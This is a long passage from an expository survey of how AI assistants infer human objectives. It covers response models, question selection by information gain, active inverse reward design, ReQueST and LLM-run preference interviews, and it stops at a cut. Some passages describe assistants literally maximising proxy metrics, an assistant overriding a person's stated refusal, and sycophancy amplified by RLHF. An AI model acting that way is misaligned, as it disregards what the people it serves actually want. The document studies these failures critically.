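Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a tea-making robot that goes wrong by taking a request literally. Asked only for tea, it would use the nearest leaves, which happen to be bad ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The assistant could make the same mistake with "I want to be healthy". Taken literally, this is an instruction to maximise health. The assistant can see only steps, weight, sleep and blood pressure, so it would probably aim for good numbers and recommend the tablet.

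If the assistant treats the sentence as evidence, it has to consider when the person said it and whether people with other objectives would have said it too. The person was thinking about evening walks and earlier nights, which serve all three candidate objectives. The sentence makes it less likely that they don't care about any of this, but it gives little evidence about how they would view a tablet they have never heard of.

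What the person could have said instead also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners take "some of the apples are red" to imply that not all of them are, since the speaker would otherwise have said "all". Suppose someone who wants a long life has a 40 per cent chance of saying "I want to be healthy", because "I want to live to ninety" is just as easy to say. Suppose also that the chance is 50 per cent for someone who wants to feel well and 80 per cent for someone who dreads the check-up, because people seldom admit to that dread. Bayes' rule then changes the assistant's probabilities for the three objectives from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.39, 0.29 and 0.31. The percentages are made up, but any plausible ones would leave all three objectives possible. An assistant that plans for the worst case would keep recommending walks, the only option that suits every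 candidate, and would withhold a strict diet from someone who would gladly have gone hungry to live a few years longer.

An evidential reading also lets a system override people. An assistant with a low $\beta$ might decide that someone who says "no tablets" doesn't really mean it. But the person has exactly that situation in mind when they refuse, so the two readings ought to agree there. The argument for looking beyond someone's literal words is strongest in situations the person never considered.

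### Mistakes that don't cancel out

The usual response model assumes that a person's mistakes are independent of each other. If they are, they average out when the assistant asks enough questions, and it identifies the true objective. But people make many of the same errors repeatedly, and asking more questions may not average those out.

A person who wants to feel well might choose plan A five times in a row because they think the assistant approves of it. With $\beta = 2$, the assistant ends up 98 per cent sure that they want a long life and gives feeling well a probability of about 0.00003. If the assistant had instead allowed a 30 per cent chance that this person always gives the answer they think it wants, the same five answers would leave a long life at 0.68, feeling well at 0.18 and good readings at 0.13. These probabilities are close to those after one answer (0.65, 0.16 and 0.18),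 as they should be, because a person who answers to please the assistant will do so all five times.

Ignorance also produces repeated errors. A person may choose the tablet because they believe it will lengthen their life. The assistant knows that it won't, so it takes the choice as a sign that they want good readings. This inference is mistaken because the values the assistant put into the formula should reflect what the person believes about the options. Evans and colleagues' program accounts for this by inferring beliefs and preferences together. When someone walks past other places to eat and towards a noodle shop that is closed, one explanation is that they like noodles and don't know about the closure. The program often can't separate beliefs from preferences on the evidence of one walk. When the assistant can ask a question, it can address the problem more easily by first explaining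 what the tablet does, although the way it explains this can affect the answer.

Short-sightedness is harder to correct by explaining things. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate a person who can see only a few steps ahead and takes a nearby reward over a distant one. A learner that assumes the usual model infers that the distant reward can't have been much better, when the person never considered it. In randomly generated problems and a driving simulation, using the wrong model harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. When the learner modeled the irrationality correctly, some kinds even made the person's preferences easier to infer.

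### Better models of how people choose

Researchers have tried to replace the usual model with ones that fit people better. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question the assumption that people compare two clips by adding up the rewards within each. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

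They propose that people judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible course of action. When actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right],$$

where $V^*$ is the best total someone could still achieve from that point. People then tend to pick the clip with less regret, with the same kind of random error as before. A miserable first week on a strict diet scores badly if the person judges only the week, and may score well if they also count where it leaves them.

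Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and payoffs of a delivery game, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The usual model had an average prediction loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54 and 57 per cent for the choices people made, so neither model predicted them well. The regret model still produced near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few preferences to learn from, while with larger samples both models produced it.

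The usual model also can't distinguish between some rewards, however much data it gets. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes the totals of two equally long clips equally, so it doesn't affect which clip people should prefer. But it can change what the system should do. A delivery van that loses 1 point per step until it arrives should hurry, while one that gains 1 point per step should never arrive, even though both rules predict the same answers.

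*Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) tested this kind of inference against a known answer. Participants were given a fixed cost of 85 units and placed bids, and the researchers inferred the cost from the bids. Estimates that assumed perfect bidding were too low and had the largest errors. Allowing for random mistakes helped somewhat, and adding risk aversion cut the squared error by a factor of about ten, though the estimated cost was still too low.

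Designers can also influence how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trains participants to judge clips by a chosen rule, or rewords the question to encourage this. Rewording brought answers closer to the rule, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings. This approach may be reasonable for delivery vans, but it would be risky for the household assistant, because someone who has learned a rule for answering questions about their own life may report the rule instead of what they want.

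### Answers from more than one person

Suppose the assistant has to choose one diet for three people who share a kitchen. Diet A is worth 2 more than diet B to two of them and 5 less to the third. With $\beta = 1$, the first two pick A 88 per cent of the time and the third almost never does, so A gets 59 per cent of the answers overall. A system that pools these answers and fits a single Bradley–Terry model estimates that A is better by 0.36, although B is better by an average of 0.33 across the three people.

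Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much such pooling can reduce average satisfaction. The Bradley–Terry model can recover one person's values, apart from a constant, if that person makes enough comparisons. But if the answers are unlabelled and come from many people, each of whom may have answered only once, the system can't even sort those people into groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the system can't identify the types of people answering from choices between two options, and would need rankings of three or more. The household assistant is better placed than a language model developer because it can keep a separate record for each person in the kitchen.

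A single person can apply different standards too, perhaps thinking about energy when they compare A with B and about the doctor when they compare B with C. They may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of values can reproduce those choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four replies in which b beats d 98 per cent of the time, d beats c 94 per cent and c beats b 64 per cent. By one measure, people's choices favour the pair a and b. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives that pair the lower average score, so a system that relied on the fit would move away from it.

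### How much error a wrong model causes

No response model will be exactly right. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. For someone building an assistant, it matters more whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the objective.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a system can infer a very wrong reward even when its model of how a person behaves is nearly correct. When the person can choose from a continuous range of actions, then however close the model is to the truth, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of the largest error possible. But this person is unusual, because their behaviour departs from the model at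 precisely the actions that the system happened to record.

They also prove a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour depends on their objective in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to them must never cause them to switch to vanilla. In that case,

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the response model},$$

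where the error in the model is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and $c$ reflects how sharply behaviour depends on the objective. Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The closer the model came to how these people really played, the more accurate the inferred reward became. The unknown reward in that game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so this was an easy case.

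They warn that relying on the guarantee when its condition fails could lead to very bad inferences without anyone noticing. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is weak if $c$ is small, which happens when people with different objectives behave almost alike. The assistant's record of evening walks has this problem, and so does any question that all three kinds of people would answer the same way.

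## How the system picks its next question

The household assistant could ask the person to compare hundreds of pairs of plans, but the person will tolerate perhaps five such questions. The assistant should skip any question that everybody answers the same way. It should also skip questions that people answer at random, which is easier to get wrong because random answers are hard to predict and so seem informative.

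Information gain, a widely used measure for ranking questions, rules out both kinds. It is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, their entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. The information gain of a query is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if it knew the person's objective $\theta$:

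$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\right].$$

Take the earlier choice between plans A and B, with $\beta = 2$. The assistant expects the answer "A" with probability 0.58, so its uncertainty about the answer is 0.98 bits. If it knew that the person wanted a long life, it would expect "A" with probability 0.88, which leaves 0.53 bits. Someone who wants to feel well answers "B" just as reliably, which also leaves 0.53 bits. Someone who wants good readings has no preference and might as well toss a coin, which leaves a full bit. Weighted by the priors, the remaining uncertainty is

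$$0.5 \times 0.53 + 0.3 \times 0.53 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.62,$$

so the information gain is $0.98 - 0.62 = 0.36$ bits. The assistant starts with 1.49 bits of uncertainty about the objective, and on average this question removes about a quarter of it.

Suppose the assistant asks whether to suggest the walk at seven or at ten past. None of the three objectives favours either time, so both answers are equally likely and the first term is one bit. An assistant that considered only the first term would prefer this question to the one about A and B. But knowing the objective wouldn't help it predict the answer, so the second term is also one bit and the information gain is zero.

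### Questions people can answer

Some earlier methods did favour questions of this sort. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) examines volume removal, a popular method that aims to eliminate as many wrong candidates as possible with each answer. If the right speed for a robot could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method would split the range in the middle and ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, speeds that hardly anyone could tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives the highest possible score to two identical options, which get the lowest score under information gain.

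User studies also compared the two methods, with 15 people using simulated robots and 12 using a real one. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen each question. In every task, people rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

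The participants had first ranked the relevant features in plain language, to encourage them to answer consistently. Someone at home wouldn't normally do this. The method also accounts for only one kind of difficulty, a near-tie in total value. If two plans differed in a dozen ways but their total values were far apart, it would treat the choice as easy, even though a person might struggle with it.

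### Choosing between reward functions

The same measure can select questions about objectives themselves. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) builds on inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants. In the paper's example, Alice is setting up a program to buy flights. She wants cheap ones, but would pay \$5 to avoid a stop and \$3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. The best flight on her screen is a \$7 nonstop. She first tells the program to minimise price, and it picks a \$6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the \$7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. She never mentioned red-eyes because the program never wrongly picked one. The next time it books a flight, it buys a cheap red-eye.

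From Alice's final reward function, inverse reward design learns only that the nonstop flight was the best on the screen. Active Inverse Reward Design also has her choose between two reward functions that ignore stops but treat price and red-eyes differently. Given the flights on her screen, the program would buy an \$8 daytime flight under the first and a \$6 red-eye under the second. Alice wants neither flight, but she would pay \$3 to avoid a red-eye and this one saves only \$2, so she chooses the first function. Her choice gives the program evidence about red-eyes before it has bought one.

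A choice between inferior options reveals more here because when Alice picks her favourite, she doesn't show how she ranks the others. If she can pick from all possible reward functions, she picks one that buys the \$7 flight, and she will do the same if asked again. Suppose five reward functions lead to five different flights and Alice never makes a mistake. One choice among all five has only five possible results, but comparing them two at a time can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings is hers.

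The household assistant would likewise learn more by asking someone to choose between the tablet and the strict diet than by also offering the evening walk, which suits all three objectives.

Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of query. In a discrete query, Alice chooses from a short list of reward functions and can see what each would do. In a feature query, she sets the weights of one to three features herself, perhaps with sliders, while the system fixes the rest. Fixing the rest lets her see what each setting would do in a particular situation, so she doesn't have to name a correct weight in the abstract. A feature query also covers many reward functions at once, and she doesn't have to compare two that differ on every feature.

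To build a discrete query, the system chooses five reward functions from a pool of 100. There are about 75 million possible combinations, too many to check. The greedy algorithm starts with one reward function at random, tries each of the others alongside it, and keeps whichever gives the highest information gain. It repeats this until it has five, which takes about 500 evaluations. For a feature query, the system chooses the free features in the same way, then adjusts the fixed weights to make the question as informative as possible. A pool of 100 is enough because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, a degeneracy that Ng and Russell described.

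### What the simulations showed

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, each with 20 features. In one, the system chose among 100 flights. In the other, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. The true reward function was one of up to a million candidates. The system asked 20 queries about a single training situation, and the researchers measured its regret in 100 new situations.

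In a first experiment with 10,000 possible rewards, as few as five small queries led to lower regret than one choice from the full set, even when the queries were selected at random. Choosing from the full set did better on the first query because it quickly finds the best behaviour in training. Selecting queries by information gain did much better than selecting them at random, especially later, when a random query is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains. The greedy algorithm did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries.

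In another experiment, the true reward also depended on combinations of features, which added hundreds of terms. The system could learn this reward from queries about simple weighted sums, as long as its candidates included such combinations. When its candidates included only simple sums, it reached high certainty but still had high regret. Good questions therefore don't make up for a list of candidates that lacks the right one.

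A simulated designer, not a human, answered all of these queries. It made random errors with $\beta = 0.5$, and the system's response model was perfect because it assumed the same value. The experiments also assumed that people answer long lists as accurately as short ones, which the paper calls unrealistic.

Another limit would remain even with real people, and inverse reward design faced the same one with lava. If none of the flights on Alice's screen is a red-eye, no question about those flights can reveal how she feels about red-eyes.

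### More situations and more caution

In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) groups the situations a system meets in use into batches. The system selects one query for the whole batch, and the person answers it separately for each situation, because a reward function may work well in one and badly in another. When Liampas tried asking for a single overall answer instead, the system never settled on one reward function.

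While the objective is still uncertain, the system plans cautiously, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot did around lava. On simulated grids, the new method identified the true reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. The original method, with one training situation, came close after about 50 answers but never identified it exactly. When each batch introduced new features, the new method needed about 40 answers.

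These answers were simulated too, and Liampas ran the original method with a way of selecting queries that takes less computation than the method's best one. Under the strictest settings, caution also kept the simulated robot near its starting point, where it could be sure of the rewards, and it didn't go after larger ones.

### Asking about invented behaviour

A system can also invent the situations it asks about. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) present a method for this, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, and illustrate it with a runaway train. Someone who judges acts by their results and someone who judges them by moral rules will agree in most cases, such as when the other track is empty. To find out which view a person holds, the system has to ask about a rare case in which switching tracks would save several people and kill one.

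ReQueST first learns a simulator from recorded movement, then uses it to compose short sequences of behaviour. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Ideally, the system would choose the sequences whose labels would most improve its later performance, but calculating this is infeasible. Reddy and colleagues instead generate four kinds:

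- sequences on which the networks disagree most;
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the system wrongly considers good;
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger;
- sequences unlike any that the user has already labelled.

In one test, an agent learned to reach a goal from one corner of a square, then had to reach it from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST had invented positions inside the trap and asked about them, and the resulting agent never entered it. Agents trained only on movement in the original setting failed 75 per cent of the time. The users in these tests were also simulated.

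Invented cases can become too strange to judge, so ReQueST has a setting that trades realism against informativeness. The best setting depended on the task. Unrealistic positions were essential for learning about the trap, while a car-racing game worked best with fully realistic clips.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena so that the system could learn to simulate it. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve of how good each moment was. The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls off the edge than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them were mistakes by the contractors. Ordinary reinforcement learning needed over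 900 falls to learn to avoid the edge.

This shows that people can label invented behaviour well enough to train an agent. It doesn't show that the method can discover what someone wants, because the researchers told the contractors to reward getting closer to apples and penalise getting near the edge. The method also assumes that people can recognise danger when they see it, which is reasonable for a cliff edge but less so for a diet that does harm over twenty years. The assistant would also need a believable simulation of a month on the tablet. Leike and Reddy (2019) acknowledge in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that such simulations can be hard to obtain even for visual tasks with complex dynamics.

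### Information that changes a decision

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the objective as worth removing, though some of it makes no difference to what the system should do. As *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) notes, a system can often make a good or even optimal decision without complete information about what someone values. An alternative is to choose questions by their expected value of information, which *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines as the expected improvement in the system's best recommendation:

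$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, EU^*(P_r) - EU^*(P).$$

Here $r$ is a possible answer to query $q$, and $P$ and $P_r$ are the system's beliefs before and after that answer. $EU^*$ is the expected value of the best recommendation given those beliefs.

Suppose the assistant has to recommend plan A or plan B, with the values from the earlier table. Given its priors, A is worth 0.6 on average and B 0.4, so without asking it would recommend A. If it asks first and recommends whichever plan the person chooses, the average rises to 0.80, so the question is worth 0.20. Now suppose the assistant can also recommend the evening walk, which is worth 0.9 under all three objectives. The question's information gain is still 0.36 bits, but the average value of plan A rises only to 0.85 if the person answers "A", and that of plan B only to 0.74 if they answer "B". Both are below 0.9, so the assistant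 would recommend the walk whatever the person said, and the question is worth nothing for this decision.

*Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) uses both kinds of measure to choose questions for users of a recommendation system. Decision value suits such a system because there is a definite set of items to recommend. It suits the assistant less well, because nobody knows which tablets and diets will come up over the next ten years. A question whose answer doesn't affect tonight's walk may matter a great deal when the doctor suggests a new drug.

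In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues offer a compromise in which the designer specifies when two reward functions count as similar, for example when they rank a given set of behaviours similarly. The system then chooses questions after which the remaining plausible candidates should be similar by that standard. If the assistant will only ever have to decide about diets, it can stop trying to find out whether the user wants to feel well or wants good readings, since it wouldn't recommend the strict diet in either case.

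They tested this on rewards that a system learned in one setting and had to apply in another. In one case, the system asked about a simulated robot arm that held a spoon for a patient, and then had to control a different model of arm. In another, it learned what makes a comment good from a forum about pets and applied this to a forum about philosophy. The rewards their method learned carried over up to 85 per cent better than those learned by maximising information gain. The answers were again simulated. The method also requires the designer to know roughly where the system will apply the reward.

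### When to stop asking

Every question takes some of the person's time and patience, and the tenth similar question probably takes more than the first. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this burden from each query's information gain, and the system stops asking when even the best query scores below zero. They offer a proof that this rule is optimal.

The proof compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions. But a system can also ask a second question only if the first answer contradicts its belief, and this can be worthwhile even when the system would stop under the rule. Suppose the system is 90 per cent sure which of two objectives a person has, answers are 88 per cent reliable, and each question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.2 bits. One question yields 0.19 bits on average, so the system stops under the rule. But about one answer in five would contradict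 its belief and leave the two objectives almost equally likely, and a second question would then yield 0.47 bits. Asking one question, and a second only after a contradictory answer, yields on average about 0.04 bits more than the total penalty.

Looking only one question ahead can also mislead a system that chooses questions by decision value. With the evening walk available, a single question about plans A and B had no decision value, but two independent answers of "A" in a row would raise plan A to 0.93, just above the walk. Planning whole sequences of questions would solve both problems, but the computation quickly becomes too large. Ellis and colleagues report that even choosing questions one at a time by information gain has no known guarantee of a near-optimal result. They attribute this observation to a later paper by Bıyık's group, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources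 of Human Feedback* (2020).

That paper and *Asking Easy Questions* both tested the stopping rule on simulated users, and it ended the questioning close to the best point. But the cost assigned to each question in these tests had little to do with a person's time. It was lower for questions that mainly varied one feature, and the researchers tuned its overall level so that the rule took effect roughly when the learned reward stopped improving. A designer with real users would have to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of a user's time. Decision value makes this easier because it is at least in the same units as the benefit of a better plan.

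### When careful selection doesn't help

All these calculations depend on the system's current beliefs and its response model, so if either is badly wrong, the chosen question may be no better than a random one. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed partway through up to 50 comparisons. With five features, a method based on information gain usually recovered from the change and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, it often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its later questions using answers that no longer applied.

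In simulations, choosing questions by information gain had little or no benefit over choosing them at random when the simulated person's way of deciding differed greatly from anything the system could represent, or when the person's underlying preferences varied a lot from one question to the next. Ordinary random errors did much less harm, and information gain still beat random selection even when errors were frequent.

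The changing preferences in these simulations have some basis in human data. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, making 60 comparisons in each of ten daily sessions. Many participants weighed the patients' characteristics quite differently from one session to the next. When the same comparison came up again, people in some cases departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time. So the household assistant might do well to mix a few random questions with the selected ones and repeat an early question later.

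Information gain also depends on the list of candidates. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that an open-ended conversation may offer many discoveries worth pursuing, with no predefined unknown to resolve or particular decision to inform. If the person walks because a neighbour does, the assistant could learn this by asking whether they walk with anyone. But a "yes" is equally likely under all three of its candidate objectives, so the question has zero information gain and the assistant never asks it.

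## Asking about objectives in ordinary language

Suppose the household assistant asks "What gets you out of the house in the evening?" and the person replies that the neighbour knocks at seven. The assistant can ask this without already having a candidate objective about neighbours, and it can form one from the answer. However, it has to interpret whatever the person types, which may be a story or a complaint about the weather. A language model can do this, write the next question based on the reply, and later use the whole conversation to decide what to recommend.

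In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this approach on people. They call it generative active task elicitation (GATE).

### How the interview works

GPT-4 conducts the interview from written instructions. These state what it should find out, such as which online articles a person likes to read, and include every question and answer so far. GPT-4's task is to write the question that would reveal the most new information. The person types a reply, the program adds it to the record, and GPT-4 writes another question. The questions stop after five minutes.

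The system keeps only the record, with no list of candidate objectives and no posterior to update. To predict whether the person would read an article, the system gives GPT-4 the record and a description of the article, and GPT-4 outputs a probability. This makes the system very flexible, but nobody can inspect its beliefs about the person the way they could inspect the assistant's three probabilities.

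Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question. In one version, the model invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions about broader tastes, and in the third it asked open questions, for instance about the person's hobbies and what makes them enjoyable. People could type replies of any length to all three kinds. In early experiments they could also chat freely with the model, but it tended to repeat itself or to follow the latest remark and lose track of the task.

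### What five minutes of questions achieved

The study had 388 participants, each of whom used one method on one of three tasks. In the first, the system had to predict which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles a person would want to read. In the second, it had to predict in which of 28 situations they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In the third, it had to predict which of 54 strings of text they would think looked like valid email addresses. The third task concerns beliefs more than preferences, but people's ideas about valid email addresses are just as patchy.

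For comparison, some participants spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences, and GPT-4 used that paragraph in place of an interview. In the article task, two other groups labelled real news items that a program picked from a collection of 160,000, either at random or to cover a variety of topics.

Every participant then judged all the test cases for their task. The researchers measured how much more probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer than it did without any information about them. They added up this improvement over the five minutes, so a method that improved predictions early scored higher than one that reached the same improvement late.

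Open questions did significantly better than the other methods on articles and emails, and about as well as a written paragraph on the loaf of bread question. The email result is less impressive because the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information, and only the invented examples produced a significant improvement over asking nothing. Much of GATE's advantage was also speed. After the full five minutes it was generally still ahead, but often not significantly. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and usually less so when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

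The paragraphs show why an interview can help. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. People also overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, people who had described their taste in articles rated their description's coverage 5.3 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the loaf of bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

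However, participants judged the test cases right after the interview and could look back at what they had typed. The researchers told them to ignore their earlier answers if these clashed with their intuition, but could not check whether they did. Some of GATE's success may come from people staying consistent with their recent answers, which would help less when an assistant has to act on an interview from months earlier.

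### Interviews that went wrong

Li and colleagues repeated part of the study with Mixtral, an openly available model. It did about as well as GPT-4 overall, but its questions stayed on one topic for too long. After one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, it generated more than ten questions about little else. When the participant finally asked to talk about running instead, it responded with a question about whether they had read any articles on how running builds resilience, perhaps in a post-apocalyptic scenario.

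They also had a later model, GPT-4o, make predictions from the GPT-4 interviews. Open questions kept their advantage for articles but lost it for emails. In one interview, GPT-4 had asked whether an email address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, and the person had said no. GPT-4o concluded that this person would reject user@domain.edu, but they accepted it. The researchers call the "no" a noisy answer. It also makes sense if the person meant that the full stop is optional, and a careful human interviewer would have asked whether they meant optional or forbidden.

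All of these models are now several generations old. An interviewer built on a current model should lose track of the conversation less often, but the "no" would be just as ambiguous.

GATE's interviewer also asks questions because it is instructed to. In everyday use, a model has to detect unclear requests on its own. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that found explicit feedback in up to 30 per cent of chatbot conversations. The most common kind, at about 35 per cent of cases, was the user rephrasing their last message, presumably because the model had misunderstood it. Asking a question first might have prevented some of these misunderstandings, although a model that questioned every request would soon annoy users more than one that sometimes guessed wrong.

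### Putting probabilities on the questions

GATE instructs its language model to ask the most informative question, but it doesn't calculate how informative a question is. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that this may not be enough, because language models have seen few examples of efficient interviews and may just imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst.

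One possible remedy is to have the language model supply the probabilities for an ordinary calculation of information gain. Suppose it adds "company" to the assistant's list of objectives with a probability of 10 per cent. It estimates that 90 per cent of people who walk for company would say they walk with someone, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Asking whether the person walks with anyone had no information gain while company was missing from the list. Now the gain is 0.10 bits, and a "yes" raises the probability of company from 10 to 25 per cent. But the 90 and 30 per cent figures are the language model's guesses, and if they are wrong, the assistant will draw the wrong conclusion just as confidently.

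Li and colleagues ran a small test of a related idea, with language models playing the participants. The system picked news items randomly, to add variety, or by how uncertain a model was about the answer. All three methods did about equally well. This is only weak evidence against using information gain, which takes more into account than uncertainty about the answer.

The essay proposes training the interviewer instead. The training data would be a large collection of personality tests, in which each entry records a question, an answer and an anonymous number for the respondent. A language model first learns to predict how each respondent answers. A program then searches that respondent's answers for the sequence that most quickly raises

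$$\log P(\text{respondent} \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_k, a_k),$$

the log-probability that the model assigns to the right person after $k$ questions and answers. The model then trains on these efficient sequences as examples of good interviews. To go beyond the questions in existing tests, it invents thousands of imaginary people and practises new questions on them.

This proposal is untested, and its score rewards identifying a person, which isn't quite the same as learning what they want. One very unusual answer could identify someone while revealing almost nothing about their other answers. Training on imaginary people is another weakness. When Li and colleagues used language models in place of participants, the results roughly matched those from humans for articles and emails, but not for the moral question about the loaf of bread. An interviewer trained on simulated people may therefore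 be least reliable on moral questions, where a good interviewer would be most useful.

### Asking what an answer is for

A language model can also interview far more people than a research team could. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked everyone the same set of questions, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and added follow-up questions based on their replies. Claude then sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories. The largest was doing better work, at 18.8 per cent.

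Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked in follow-ups what this would make possible, they described a life outside work. Someone who wanted to automate their emails, for example, ultimately wanted more time with their family. A system that took the first answer as the objective would have optimised the emails, and Van Roy warns against rewarding a means as if it were an end in this way.

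People who are asked what lies behind a wish will usually come up with a reason, and they may choose a respectable one, such as "time with my family." Some participants in Anthropic's interviews who gave that reason may only have wanted fewer emails. The participants had also chosen to use Claude and to be interviewed by it, so their answers can't be taken to represent what the public wants. Anthropic says the interviews inform its research on how AI affects society and help shape how it builds Claude.

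### Which value is wiser

Even after learning what thousands of people want, developers must decide how a single model should serve them all. One approach is to have the public write and vote on general principles. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticize an earlier exercise of this kind, Collective Constitutional AI, for producing statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Such statements are hard to use when choosing between two replies, even though they are also hard to object to.

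They therefore ask people what they pay attention to when making a choice. Participants pick one of three messages a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent who can't get a ten-year-old to do his homework, or one from someone who wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant responds with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asks about a choice they have made, or about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to.

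GPT-4 then drops any consideration that matters only as a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend checks that it is open and quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the conversation reflects what they value. The remaining considerations go on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. Two people who both say "honesty" may get different cards, because one looks for weak evidence behind their own claims and the other looks for ways a listener might misunderstand them.

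Next, GPT-4 writes short stories about a fictional person who used to live by one card and now lives by another. Participants say whether that person became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. If a majority agrees, the program draws an arrow from the old card to the new one for that context. The cards and arrows form a network called a moral graph.

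To find the best value in each context, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm from web search in which each card passes part of its score along its arrows. Suppose participants judge card A wiser than card B, and card D wiser than card A. With PageRank's usual settings, B, A and D score 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47. D ranks first because it beat a card that had beaten another, even if A received many more votes in total. This method assumes that wisdom is transitive, so D must also be wiser than B.

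Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 Americans selected to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When the researchers showed participants where their own card had ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

The researchers also wanted people with relevant experience to have more influence, without choosing experts in advance. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As votes came in, this card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one card on one topic.

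The evidence for each arrow is thin. Each participant judged three stories, for a total of about 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. GPT-4 also wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect how the stories were told. The paper acknowledges that the model's biases could affect the result. A simple check would be to show other participants a story in which the same character moves in the opposite direction. If most of them approved of that change too, the arrow would mean very little.

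The trial did not change any model that people use. The paper leaves training to future work, though its authors had begun to train a model on a larger graph.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

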